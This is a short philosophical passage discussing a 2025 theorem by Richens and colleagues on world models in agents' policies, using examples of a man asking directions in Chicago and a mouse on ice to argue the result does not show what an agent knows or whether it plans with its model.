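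Morris doesn't know where the tower is until he asks, so he can't see the whole state of his environment and the 2025 theorem doesn't cover him. If an extended version did, and he could find his way to any building in Chicago by asking, his policy would show that he has learned how residents respond to questions, but not that he knew the map before anyone told him. He would then have his own competence at asking, but the theorem would not settle whether that is enough for him to know where the tower is.

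Richens and colleagues say they have shown that a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it for planning. They also say they can't draw conclusions about what the agent knows. "Because of ability" requires that the agent succeed by means of its model on a particular occasion, which they don't show. A mouse with a perfect model of the ice and the cheese would still get one meal in 28 because it slipped.
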